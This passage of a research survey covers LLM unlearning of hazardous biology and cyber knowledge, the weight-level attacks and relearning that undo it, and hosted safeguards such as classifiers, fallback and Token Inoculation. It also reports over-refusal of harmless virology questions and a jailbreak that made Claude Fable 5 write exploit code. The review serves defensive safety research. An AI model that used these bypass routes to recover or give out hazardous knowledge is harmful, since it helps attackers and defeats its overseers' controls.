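Several newer methods restrict which parts of the model's activity an edit can change. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing all features of a vector alike, and changes only selected ones. *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calculates, in one step, an edit that redirects each sensitive input to a neutral output, such as the end-of-text token. It protects general knowledge using 100,000 entries from Wikidata, a general database of facts, but a harmless virology question may still be too close to the target to be protected.

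*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, which Niccolò Ronchetti published in October 2026, presents a four-step method that starts from the nearby knowledge instead.

1. Collect harmless questions that closely match hazardous ones. Ronchetti took 2,076 from ConceptGuard, a benchmark that pairs each hazardous request with a harmless counterpart.
2. Run them through the model and record every vector $h$ that enters the weight matrix $W$ to be edited. Ronchetti edited matrices in the attention part of the last quarter of the layers.
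3. Find the few directions that account for most of these vectors. They are the leading eigenvectors of the average of $hh^\top$, and Ronchetti usually kept enough to cover 95% of the total. In the edited layers this took about 8% of the available dimensions. Put these directions in the columns of a matrix $V$.
4. Let the edit act only on what is left of a vector after removing those directions:

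$$W' = W + \Delta W\, P, \qquad P = I - VV^\top$$

If $h$ lies entirely within the protected directions, then $Ph = 0$ and $W'h = Wh$, so the edited matrix gives the same output as before for any change $\Delta W$ that training produces. Real harmless vectors lie mostly but not entirely within those directions, so the edit can still affect them slightly.

Protecting harmless tasks limits how much of the harmful signal the edit can change when the two overlap. In the earlier example, the harmful direction is $m = (1, 0)$ and the harmless direction is $h = (0.8, 0.6)$. Protecting $h$ leaves $Pm = (0.36, -0.48)$, which has 0.6 of the original length. The edit can act only on that part of the harmful signal and leaves the rest unchanged.

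Ronchetti tried two ways of choosing $\Delta W$. One trains a low-rank adapter by gradient ascent on hazardous cybersecurity text, with a cap on the loss to prevent collapse. The other finds the main directions of hazardous text and subtracts them in a single calculation. The adapter reduced answers to hazardous requests more. The table shows the adapter's results, in percent, before and after the edit.

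| Model | Hazardous requests answered | Hazardous cybersecurity questions correct | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 22.5 → 3.9 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.6 → 23.3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 78.0 → 66.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 98.8 → 99.6 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |

On Qwen, the edited model refused nearly all hazardous requests but still answered the hazardous multiple-choice questions almost as well as before. Ronchetti acknowledges that the edit mainly steers the model towards refusing and doesn't erase the facts. The SmolLM3 results support this reading, because that model hardly ever refused before the edit and the edit made no difference. Only Granite lost much hazardous knowledge, and it lost even more general knowledge.

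All four models still complied with at least 99.8% of the harmless requests. Ronchetti calls this compliance rate boundary accuracy, but it measures how often a model attempts an answer, not how often the answer is right, so it isn't comparable with the boundary scores in WMDP++. A Qwen adapter trained without the protection also showed no loss of compliance. The measure therefore can't show that protecting the harmless directions preserved the knowledge.

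Ronchetti didn't compare the method with RMU or NPO, didn't try to remove hazardous biology, and used no model larger than 4 billion parameters. Protecting a measured set of harmless directions is a sensible response to the damage that WMDP++ found, but nobody has yet shown that this approach removes hazardous knowledge while keeping answers to boundary questions correct.

### Facts and toxic behaviour

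Atil and colleagues argue that one forget term can't suit every target. Previous research found that models retrieve facts through fairly regular steps at particular tokens and layers, but they seem to handle toxic language differently. Atil and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic text at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which gave them one "toxicity direction" per layer. Most pairs of these directions had a cosine below 0.5, so an edit aimed at a single direction would miss most of the signal at other layers.

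For toxicity, they therefore edited nine layers at once with the forget term

$$\mathcal{L}_F = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{toxic}}} \sum_{i} \big(M^i_\theta(x) \cdot d_i\big)^2$$

where $M^i_\theta(x)$ is the vector for the last token at layer $i$ and $d_i$ is that layer's toxicity direction. The term is zero when the vector is perpendicular to the direction at every edited layer. This reduced toxicity by 6% to 24% across four models, compared with 2% to 3% for the objective they used on dangerous knowledge. Editing only one or two layers had almost no effect. The difference fits the *Deep Ignorance* team's view that expert knowledge and bad behaviour need different safeguards.

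The evidence is weaker for Atil and colleagues' new method for removing dangerous knowledge, a variant of RMU that compares only the directions of vectors, not their lengths, and adjusts $\alpha$ during training. They combine forgetting and general knowledge into one score from 0 to 1. The variant beat RMU on three models, by 0.43 to 0.40 on Mistral, 0.33 to 0.30 on Qwen and 0.35 to 0.28 on Olmo. It scored zero on Llama, probably because the edit reduced the model's general knowledge to the level of guessing. The team measured what the models retained with MMLU alone, so heavy losses in harmless virology or computer security could go undetected even in the other three models.

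## Whether edited-out knowledge stays out

Researchers usually score an edited model straight after the edit. But if a little more training brings the knowledge back, the edit has achieved much less than those scores suggest.

### How testers measure recovery

The basic test is to fine-tune the edited model and a model that never learned the subject and compare how fast they improve. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, a model edited with RMU relearned biology much faster than models trained on filtered data learned it.

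Large models rarely have a twin that never saw the subject. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test that doesn't need one. They used facts that a model can't work out from one another, such as the years of 20th-century events. If a model has really lost the founding date of the World Health Organization, learning the dates of other events won't tell it whether the answer is 1948 or 1949. Deeb and Roger edited models to forget all the facts, retrained them on four-fifths of the facts, and asked about the rest. They then calculated

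$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{edited model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining}}{\text{original model's accuracy on the same facts after retraining}}$$

For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method tested, including RMU, as long as the edit had not badly damaged other abilities. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that the retraining text didn't have to cover the forgotten subject. After training on ten unrelated examples, an RMU-edited model rose from 29.9% to 61.6% on WMDP's biology questions, close to the original model's 64.4%. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model virology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

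Deeb and Roger's test works for facts but not for skills, because nobody can divide programming into parts that teach nothing about each other. An edit could also pass the test by hiding each fact in a different part of the network. The results also depend on how the model learned the facts. When Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays by fine-tuning and then removed them, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods. Benchmarks such as TOFU also teach a model invented facts by fine-tuning, so they may make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

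### Facts that the model still recognises

Proud and Fram, of the AI company Reflection, published a wider set of tests in November 2026. They wanted an edit that a developer could apply after discovering a dangerous capability, that would withstand attempts to recover the capability, and that would leave neighbouring skills intact. No method they tried met all three requirements. They used harmless proxies for dangerous capabilities, mainly geography, film directors and Perl programming, in public models with 67 million to 8 billion parameters.

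In one experiment, Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse certain geography questions, and to name a plausible wrong place if someone removed the refusal. Both copies refused all 159 test questions. A much smaller model then suggested possible answers, such as Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa for the capital of Canada, and Proud and Fram asked the edited models whether each suggestion was right. When the list contained the true answer, the edited models chose it 90.8% of the time on average, compared with 96.2% for the unedited model.

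An attacker would not necessarily have gained much from the edited models. Over all 159 facts, including those where the list lacked the true answer, the edited models were right 83.7% of the time, while the small model's most common suggestion was right 85.2% of the time. The experiment shows that the facts survived the edit, but not that someone could use them.

RMU produced a similar split. In its deepest edits, the models' accuracy at ranking the true completion above the alternatives fell to between 47% and 60%. Yet when Proud and Fram asked about candidate answers one at a time, the same models scored the true answer highest for every fact. All 24 RMU settings they tried on geography also damaged other abilities beyond the limits they had set.

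The film-director experiment tested a defence meant to mislead attackers about how a model refuses. After an attack stripped the refusals from five defended models, they named the right director in 0% to 46% of cases, compared with 57% to 61% for models without the defence. But the defended models still ranked the right director first among four in 94% to 99% of cases. Proud and Fram are cautious about this gap because they used different questions for the two measurements, kept only attacks that left recognition at 90% or higher, and optimised the attack to remove refusals, not to recover facts. The attack may therefore have caused some of the loss in recall, and a different attack might have recovered more.

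### A skill that collapses within six steps

Proud and Fram tried to remove a skill, writing Perl, from Qwen3-8B without harming its Python or Bash. They had the model attempt each of 33 problems four times and ran the programs it wrote. Before the edit, 94% of the Perl programs worked.

In one run, RMU was applied to all 36 layers and the model was tested at short intervals. Its ability to write Perl declined slowly for more than 350 steps, but between steps 367 and 373 the number of working programs fell from 60 of 132 (45.5%) to 15 (11.4%). In a run like this, a developer who wants to remove Perl without harming Bash has very little room for error in choosing when to stop. The six-step collapse comes from a single run, although another method, which turns the model's internal activity on Perl into noise, produced a sharp one-step drop in all eight of its runs.

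The probability of correct code during training gave little indication of how much working Perl a model had lost. When that probability had fallen by the same fixed amount, models edited with NPO had lost only 8% to 15% of their working Perl, while those edited with the noise method had lost 76% to 93%. This is reason for caution about any result that rests on next-token loss alone, including much of the evidence for removable modules.

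Narrower edits were easier to control. Proud and Fram counted a stop as clean if the model had lost at least half of its Perl ability without exceeding their limits on damage to other abilities. Editing only layer 6 gave a clean stop in all five runs, while editing three or more layers gave one in at most two runs out of five. But the runs also differed in ways other than the number of layers, and Proud and Fram picked the stopping points for Perl afterwards, from saved copies of the model.

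All five models with clean single-layer edits regained at least half of their lost performance after training on eight examples. For example, a model whose share of working programs had dropped from 94% to 41% would have recovered to 68% or more.

Proud and Fram also tried to stop the all-layer edit during training, as a real developer would have to. In three of five runs, the model lost too much Bash ability before its Perl ability had fallen far enough. They then added Bash to the data the edit was supposed to protect, and the same thing happened in all five new runs. Knowledge of films was easier to remove than Perl, and every choice of layers, from one to all 36, produced at least two clean stops in five runs.

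### Small edits that rounding erases

Gentle edits do less damage, but they have another problem, which comes from how computers store numbers. Training usually keeps each weight as a 32-bit number, while developers often release weights in a 16-bit format called bf16 to save memory. The format keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. Near a weight of 0.0123, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so

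$$\text{bf16}(w_0 + \Delta w) = w_0 \quad \text{whenever } |\Delta w| < 0.00003$$

where $w_0$ is the stored weight and $\Delta w$ the change that training made. In general, any change smaller than roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of the weight disappears on conversion.

An edit that works when tested during training can therefore lose much of its effect in the released model. In two of Proud and Fram's Perl experiments, the effect on the probability of correct code was between 2.3 and 7.2 times smaller in the saved 16-bit copy than in training. The two measurements also used different arithmetic, so rounding of the stored weights may not account for the whole difference. Proud and Fram cite earlier work in which compressing an edited model to four bits per weight brought back the knowledge the edit was meant to remove.

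Rounding can also mislead someone testing whether an edit lasts. In the weakest recovery attempt on Perl, rounding the weights to 16 bits erased 82% of what the model had regained (95% interval 51% to 107%). A tester who checked only the rounded copy might have concluded that the edit was durable. After stronger attempts, the model kept almost everything it had regained, so rounding offers no protection against a determined attacker.

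Counting the weights that rounding restores doesn't reliably show how much a model's behavior will change. In eight models that Proud and Fram had fine-tuned to stop refusing, conversion erased 37% to 41% of the intended changes, but the number of harmful requests each model answered, out of 200, changed by no more than eight. It is safest to test the exact version that people will download.

### Whether finding the right weights helps

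If broad edits are hard to stop and gentle ones don't last, one alternative is to find and change only the weights or features that hold the knowledge. Proud and Fram tried four ways of doing this.

In two experiments, researchers split a model's weights into components and deleted the ones relevant to the facts they wanted to remove. In a 67-million-parameter model, no setting could delete any of 34 facts without harming others, even though the researchers fitted the method to those facts. In a larger model, deleting components reduced accuracy on film directors from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it began to damage facts about neighbouring films. Ordinary RMU, without localization, lowered accuracy by about 70 percentage points, but the researchers didn't check its side effects at that level of removal.

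Proud and Fram also tested PISCES, Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method of finding and erasing a concept's features. As in the original experiments, it resisted recovery better than RMU. But when they applied the same edit to randomly chosen features, several of those models resisted recovery too. This weakens the explanation that PISCES lasts longer because it finds the right features. The advantage may come instead from the way it rewrites the weights. Proud and Fram call the test inconclusive because their random edits had removed less to begin with and the set of controls was incomplete.

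The fourth approach reset the vectors that represent particular names when text enters the model. Recall of facts about those names dropped to 6%, and copying in vectors from another model restored it to between 77% and 82%. The copied vectors carry facts themselves, so it is unclear how much of the knowledge had survived deeper in the network. The approach also needs a separate token for each name, and only 1 of the 307 names checked in Qwen3 had one.

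Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning after training isn't yet enough on its own to justify releasing an open-weight model. They acknowledge that they used neither real weapons-related tasks nor models as large as the leading ones, that several results come from exploratory runs, and that other attempts to recover the removed knowledge might succeed where theirs failed. Because dangerous work usually involves many steps, they suggest, but haven't yet tested, that breaking the links between steps might be more selective than erasing individual facts.

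### Why the knowledge returns so easily

An edit only has to change the model's answers, and the easiest way to do that is often to leave the knowledge in place and add something that cancels it. Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the score of the right answer. Training could reduce that 5 to zero, or it could make a second neuron, which previously had no effect, subtract 5. The answers look the same in both cases. But if later training weakens the second neuron until it subtracts only 1, the right answer regains most of its score.

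Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, call these newly recruited weights spurious suppressors. To find them, they estimate how much each weight $\theta_i$ contributes to an unwanted answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$A_i = \theta_i \cdot \frac{\partial \log P_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

A positive $A_i$ means that the weight promotes the answer. If $A_i$ is zero or negative, the weight has no effect on the answer or suppresses it, and an edit that changes the weight is probably adding a mechanism that suppresses the answer rather than removing the knowledge.

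Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, look at directions in the model's internal vectors instead of individual weights. When they ran the forget set through Llama 3.1 8B, a few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation between the vectors. Unlearning made its largest changes along those directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of those changes. Changes along the many minor directions were smaller but lasted better.

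They derive an approximate formula for the share of a change that retraining reverses along direction $k$:

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the vectors along that direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. If ten steps reverse 90% of the change along one direction, they reverse only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, and reversing 90% there would take a thousand steps. The derivation assumes the network is roughly linear near its starting weights, which is reasonable only for modest amounts of training.

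This could also explain why retraining on some facts brings back others. Many passages share the dominant directions, so retraining on any text that pushes the model back along them helps restore everything the edit disrupted there.

### Training against simulated attacks

One remedy is to practise against the attacker. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start from a model with an ordinary safeguard. At each step they simulate several fine-tuning attacks on it, then adjust the original weights so that the attacked versions do worse. In slightly simplified form, they minimise

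$$\lambda_T\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}}\big[\mathcal{L}_T(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_R\, \mathcal{L}_R(\theta)$$

where $a(\theta)$ is the model after attack $a$, $\mathcal{L}_T$ is low when the attacked model still lacks the capability, $\mathcal{L}_R$ is the usual retain term, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance. The choice of $\mathcal{L}_T$ mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues simply tried to keep the attacker's loss high, it was high for the first few steps of the simulated attack and then quickly fell. Making the attacked model as uncertain as possible about its next token eventually worked throughout the attack.

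The method's main drawback is the amount of computing it needs, since every update of the weights involves several simulated rounds of fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning in tests with up to 26 attacks, and that their models kept a level of general ability similar to that of models treated with other methods.

Later tests were less favourable. Deeb and Roger note that one common type of fine-tuning defeated the method even in Tamirisa and colleagues' own paper. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav raised the success rate of harmful requests against models with defences of this kind from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. In *TamperBench* (2026), Hossain, Kowal and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds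 of tampering. The defences largely failed once the researchers tuned each attack to each model. Both 2026 papers study harmful behaviour in general, not only hazardous knowledge, but a method that fails to stop harmful answers has probably not erased the knowledge behind them.

Protecting a model is difficult because the developer has to guess the attacks in advance. Proud and Fram trained models to keep refusing despite one kind of tampering. Under that attack, these models still refused at least 89% of the time, while models with ordinary refusal training no longer refused at all. But fine-tuning broke both kinds of model within eight steps, the smallest number they measured.

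### Flatter loss landscapes

Instead of simulating whole attacks, a developer can require the edit to survive any small change to the weights. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, write this as

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho}\; \ell_f(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta)$$

where $\ell_f$ and $\ell_r$ are the forget and retain terms, $\delta$ is a change to the weights and $\rho$ limits its size. The inner step looks for the small change that does most to undo the forgetting, and the outer step trains the model to keep forgetting in spite of it. For a small $\rho$, the worst change points along the gradient $\nabla \ell_f$, and the forget term becomes approximately

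$$\ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla \ell_f(\theta)\|$$

Training then tends toward weights where a small step in any direction barely changes the forget loss. Each update needs a second gradient calculation, which takes much less compute than simulating several attacks.

But an attacker isn't limited to small steps. When Lee and colleagues compared this method with others on Korean and arithmetic, much of its protection disappeared after long retraining. Xiao and colleagues tested it in several combinations on Llama 3.1 8B and found that it helped inconsistently. On hazardous biology, adding it to RMU lowered accuracy after retraining only from 49.8% to 49.0%. One combination did much better on cybersecurity, where accuracy after retraining was 28.5%, compared with 31.6% for Xiao and colleagues' own method. Some combinations also reduced general knowledge, once by nearly 8 points on MMLU.

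### Editing minor directions and blocking suppressors

Xiao and colleagues' remedy follows from their explanation. Before calculating the forget loss, they subtract the dominant directions $v_k$ from each internal vector $h$:

$$h' = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (h \cdot v_k)\, v_k$$

The loss then sees mostly the minor directions, so training concentrates the edit there. ($v_0$ is the direction of the average vector, and $K$ is the number of directions they remove.)

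They evaluated it with Deeb and Roger's test, retraining each model on four-fifths of the forget set. The table shows percentage scores on hazardous biology, where guessing would score about 25%. "MLP breaking" pushes each MLP's output to be perpendicular to its original output, much as circuit breaking does. CIR is an earlier method that removes widely shared directions from the weight updates.

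| Method | MMLU | Hazardous biology | Hazardous biology after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 64.0 | – |
| RMU | 45.5 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU, minor directions | 46.5 | 28.0 | 48.7 |
| MLP breaking | 58.7 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP breaking, CIR | 64.8 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP breaking, CIR, minor directions | 64.5 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

The last row is impressive because retraining barely raised the score above guessing, and the edit lowered the MMLU score by less than a point. But most of the improvement came from CIR, which cut the score after retraining from 58.8% to 29.7%. Focusing on minor directions took off another 3.3 points, and only about 1 point when added to plain RMU. The final score also uses only about 29 biology questions, the held-out fifth of a set of 144, so 3.3 points is roughly one question. Similar gains on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B make chance a less likely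 explanation.

In their hardest test, Xiao and colleagues also gave the attacker the original model, whose internal activity served as a guide for repairing the edited one. Accuracy on biology rose only from 23.9% to 28.0%. This is good evidence that the edit did more than superficially suppress the knowledge. It is weaker evidence that the edit would withstand an attacker who can retrain the model on text containing the missing facts. The researchers also didn't measure damage to boundary knowledge.

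Li and colleagues' method, FDCU, blocks suppressors directly. It multiplies each weight's update by two factors. One shrinks the update if the weight matters for harmless text, and the other shrinks it if the weight wasn't already promoting the unwanted answer. The remaining change falls mostly on weights that helped produce the answer. The developer has to store extra statistics about the weights, and Li and colleagues save memory by editing only some of the middle layers.

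In FDCU's strongest test on hazardous knowledge, the edited models were retrained on a fifth of the forget set. On Llama 3 8B, the biology score rose from 31.9% to 32.5% with FDCU and from 37.6% to 52.4% with gradient ascent. CIR finished at 33.4%, less than a point above FDCU, and did slightly better than FDCU on cybersecurity. FDCU also uses CIR's forget loss when editing hazardous knowledge, so it is hard to credit the result to blocking suppressors.

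The best evidence for that idea comes from a separate experiment on harmful requests. Before retraining, the refusal rate was almost the same with the suppressor factor off (90.5%) as with it on (91.0%). After retraining, it was 81.2% with the factor off and 88.6% with it on. Blocking suppressors therefore seems to make refusals last longer, but it is less clear whether it does much to keep expert knowledge out.

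### Distilling the edited model into a fresh one

The remedies so far all keep the old weights, which may still hold traces of the knowledge. Lee and colleagues discard them. They first apply an ordinary unlearning method, then train a randomly initialised network to copy the edited model's outputs, a process called distillation. The new network learns only from those outputs, so it cannot acquire the suppressed knowledge if that knowledge no longer affects them.

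In experiments with Korean and arithmetic, the distilled models relearned the unwanted subject much more slowly than the edited models they had copied, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The result depends on the quality of the first edit. RMU did relatively badly on arithmetic, where its edited model kept only 62% accuracy on the wanted tasks, compared with 80% for MaxEnt.

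Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one instead of replacing it. They mix the edited weights with random noise $N$,

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{edited}} + \alpha\beta N$$

and then repair the damage by distillation. $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$ the network starts again from random weights. Larger values of $\alpha$ made the removal last longer but needed more repair. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering needs labels for all of it.

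That is still most of the cost of retraining, which unlearning is supposed to avoid. Many developers already plan to distil a large model into a cheaper one, and for them the extra cost is much smaller because they can do the unlearning first.

The most realistic test used Gemma 2 2B, WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, and seven different attempts to recover the removed knowledge. Distillation slowed relearning in every case, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, and other methods offered a similar balance between durability and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original training did. A full-length distillation of a capable model would settle this, but nobody has published one yet.

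Distillation also can't correct a careless edit. If the edit removed harmless virology along with the dangerous kind, the new network will learn from the edited model's wrong answers on both, and the harmless knowledge will be as hard to restore as the dangerous knowledge.

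## Keeping the knowledge and restricting who can use it

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can leave all the model's knowledge in the weights and control which requests the model answers, and for whom. A vetted vaccine researcher can then use the full model while the public uses a restricted version. This preserves boundary knowledge, but it also preserves the dangerous knowledge, so safety depends entirely on the controls.

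### Four ways to restrict a hosted model

Developers mostly rely on four safeguards, usually in combination.

| Safeguard | Information it uses | What happens | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The conversation | The model declines to answer | Refusing harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, or answering disguised ones |
| Classifiers | The request and the answer | A separate program blocks the exchange | False alarms, missed dangers |
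| Fallback | The classifier's result | A weaker model answers instead | A model too weak for an honest scientist, or strong enough to help an attacker |
| Vetting | Who the user is and what they work on | The developer relaxes some safeguards for that user | Excluding honest people without the right employer, or admitting someone who misuses the model |

Refusal training fine-tunes the model on dangerous requests paired with refusals. It needs no extra software, but the model tends to refuse other requests too. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B to refuse hazardous biology questions, and the model also refused 97 of the 166 virology questions in the MMLU benchmark.

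According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company builds its classifiers by writing rules for what to allow and block, creating training examples based on those rules, and training the classifiers on the examples.

The developer also has to choose how suspicious a request must be before the classifier blocks it. Suppose a request has probability $p$ of coming from an attacker. Blocking an honest user costs $C_{\text{block}}$ and helping an attacker costs $C_{\text{miss}}$. Blocking is then the better choice when

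$$p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{block}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{\text{block}}}{C_{\text{block}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If helping an attacker is 20,000 times as bad as blocking an honest user, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.005% chance of coming from an attacker. That includes a request that is 99.99% likely to be innocent.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. The margin makes many jailbreaks less useful, because a prompt that gets slightly past the classifier may reach only harmless material. Anthropic distinguishes these minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class.

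Fallback makes false alarms less harmful, since the user still gets an answer. If it reduced $C_{\text{block}}$ by 90%, the threshold would fall about tenfold, and the developer could justify blocking even more requests. This may be why a company that has fallback can use very broad classifiers.

A classifier that judges one conversation at a time can miss an attacker who splits a dangerous project into innocent-looking requests. Anthropic therefore decided to store all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days so it could look for patterns across requests.

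### Token Inoculation

Lee, Han and Yun at NAVER, a different team from the one that ran the distillation experiments, developed Token Inoculation so that a model could refuse hazardous questions without avoiding the whole subject. The method trains the model both to refuse and to answer hazardous questions. A special marker, which only the operator's system can insert in the right place, determines which it does.

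1. They give every sentence in 5,000 papers from the WMDP forget set a hazard score. To do this, they convert sentences to vectors and find the direction that leads from sentences with clinical keywords to sentences with keywords about manipulation. The score is the cosine between a sentence's vector and that direction.
2. They put the marker in front of each sentence that scores above 0.15, which is about 40% of them, and continue pretraining an existing model on the result, along with 10,000 Wikipedia documents.
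3. They fine-tune the model on 2,000 hazardous questions with the marker just before the answer. They also include 500 of the same questions with no marker and a refusal, plus about 7,000 ordinary examples.
4. The operator serves the model without the marker, so it refuses.

The training rewards the model only for responding to the marker, never for writing it. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B when it had to write its own answers and other language models judged them. "Usable detail" means at least one of three judges found procedures, quantities, materials or similar specifics in the response. All figures are percentages of questions.

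| Version | Hazardous questions refused | Hazardous questions answered with usable detail | Virology questions correct | Virology questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 45.0 | 34.3 | 0.0 |
| Token Inoculation | 87.9 | 6.9 | 29.5 | 30.1 |
| Refusal training alone | 94.7 | 3.5 | 21.7 | 48.2 |
| RMU | 0.4 | 13.8 | 24.7 | 0.0 |

Lee and colleagues combine the share of hazardous accuracy that a method takes away with the share of virology accuracy that it keeps. Token Inoculation reduced correct hazardous answers from 42.7% to 5.3%, which gives

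$$\text{safety} = 1 - \frac{5.3}{42.7} \approx 0.88, \qquad \text{utility} = \frac{29.5}{34.3} \approx 0.86, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{2 \times 0.88 \times 0.86}{0.88 + 0.86} \approx 0.87$$

Refusal training alone and RMU both score 0.76. The RMU model rarely refuses and mostly gives wrong answers, but a wrong answer can still contain useful details. Refusal training alone leaks the least, so a developer who cared only about safety might prefer it. Token Inoculation still refuses nearly a third of ordinary virology questions, which would frustrate users such as medical students.

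Results were weaker on some other models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method lowered the average score on harmless multiple-choice questions from 71.9% to 56.2%. The model still answered 30.2% of the hazardous questions correctly.

Lee and colleagues claim that a model refuses more precisely when it knows more about what it is refusing. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers in the hazardous training examples from 30% to 100%. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs. Rathi and Radford's filtered models had trouble telling one medical field from another, which is consistent with the claim.

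Users of a hosted model gain nothing by typing the marker into a question. When Lee and colleagues tried it, refusals of hazardous questions rose slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%. In training, the marker appeared at the start of the model's answer, where only the operator's system can write.

Someone who has the weights also controls that position. They could insert the marker, much as a tester enters the password for a password-locked model, and the model would probably then give the hazardous answers. An open release would therefore give attackers both the knowledge and the means to unlock it. Lee and colleagues exclude such attackers from their claims and say that open weights would need further defences.

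### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic provides the best-documented commercial example. In April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing. On June 9, it released the successor to everyone as Claude Fable 5 and to the Glasswing group as Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted and the cybersecurity safeguards in place. These versions resemble the capability profiles that Roland and colleagues define, except that classifiers enforce the restrictions and every version has the same weights.

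When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or a suspected attempt to train a competing model on Claude's answers (distillation), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the system told the user about the switch. According to Anthropic, this affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

The biology classifier covered most of biology. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons, but no longer thought that was enough. One reason was a test on adeno-associated viruses, which carry genes into patients' cells in gene therapy. Mythos-class models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's shell, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

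Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all universal jailbreaks, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and difficult enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

### The withdrawal and return

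On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that other models, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, and concluded that the prompt had reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but comparing the results with those of weaker models is a sensible way to judge a jailbreak because it shows whether an attacker gains help they couldn't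 get elsewhere.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the government first approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

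Developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began drafting a scale with four criteria:

- how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first.

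### What outside testers could measure

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how several organisations tried to evaluate Fable 5 in the short time before the withdrawal and found that they were partly testing Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered flagged questions, and in the coding tool only a separate log entry recorded the switch. Developers who connected to the model directly got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback.

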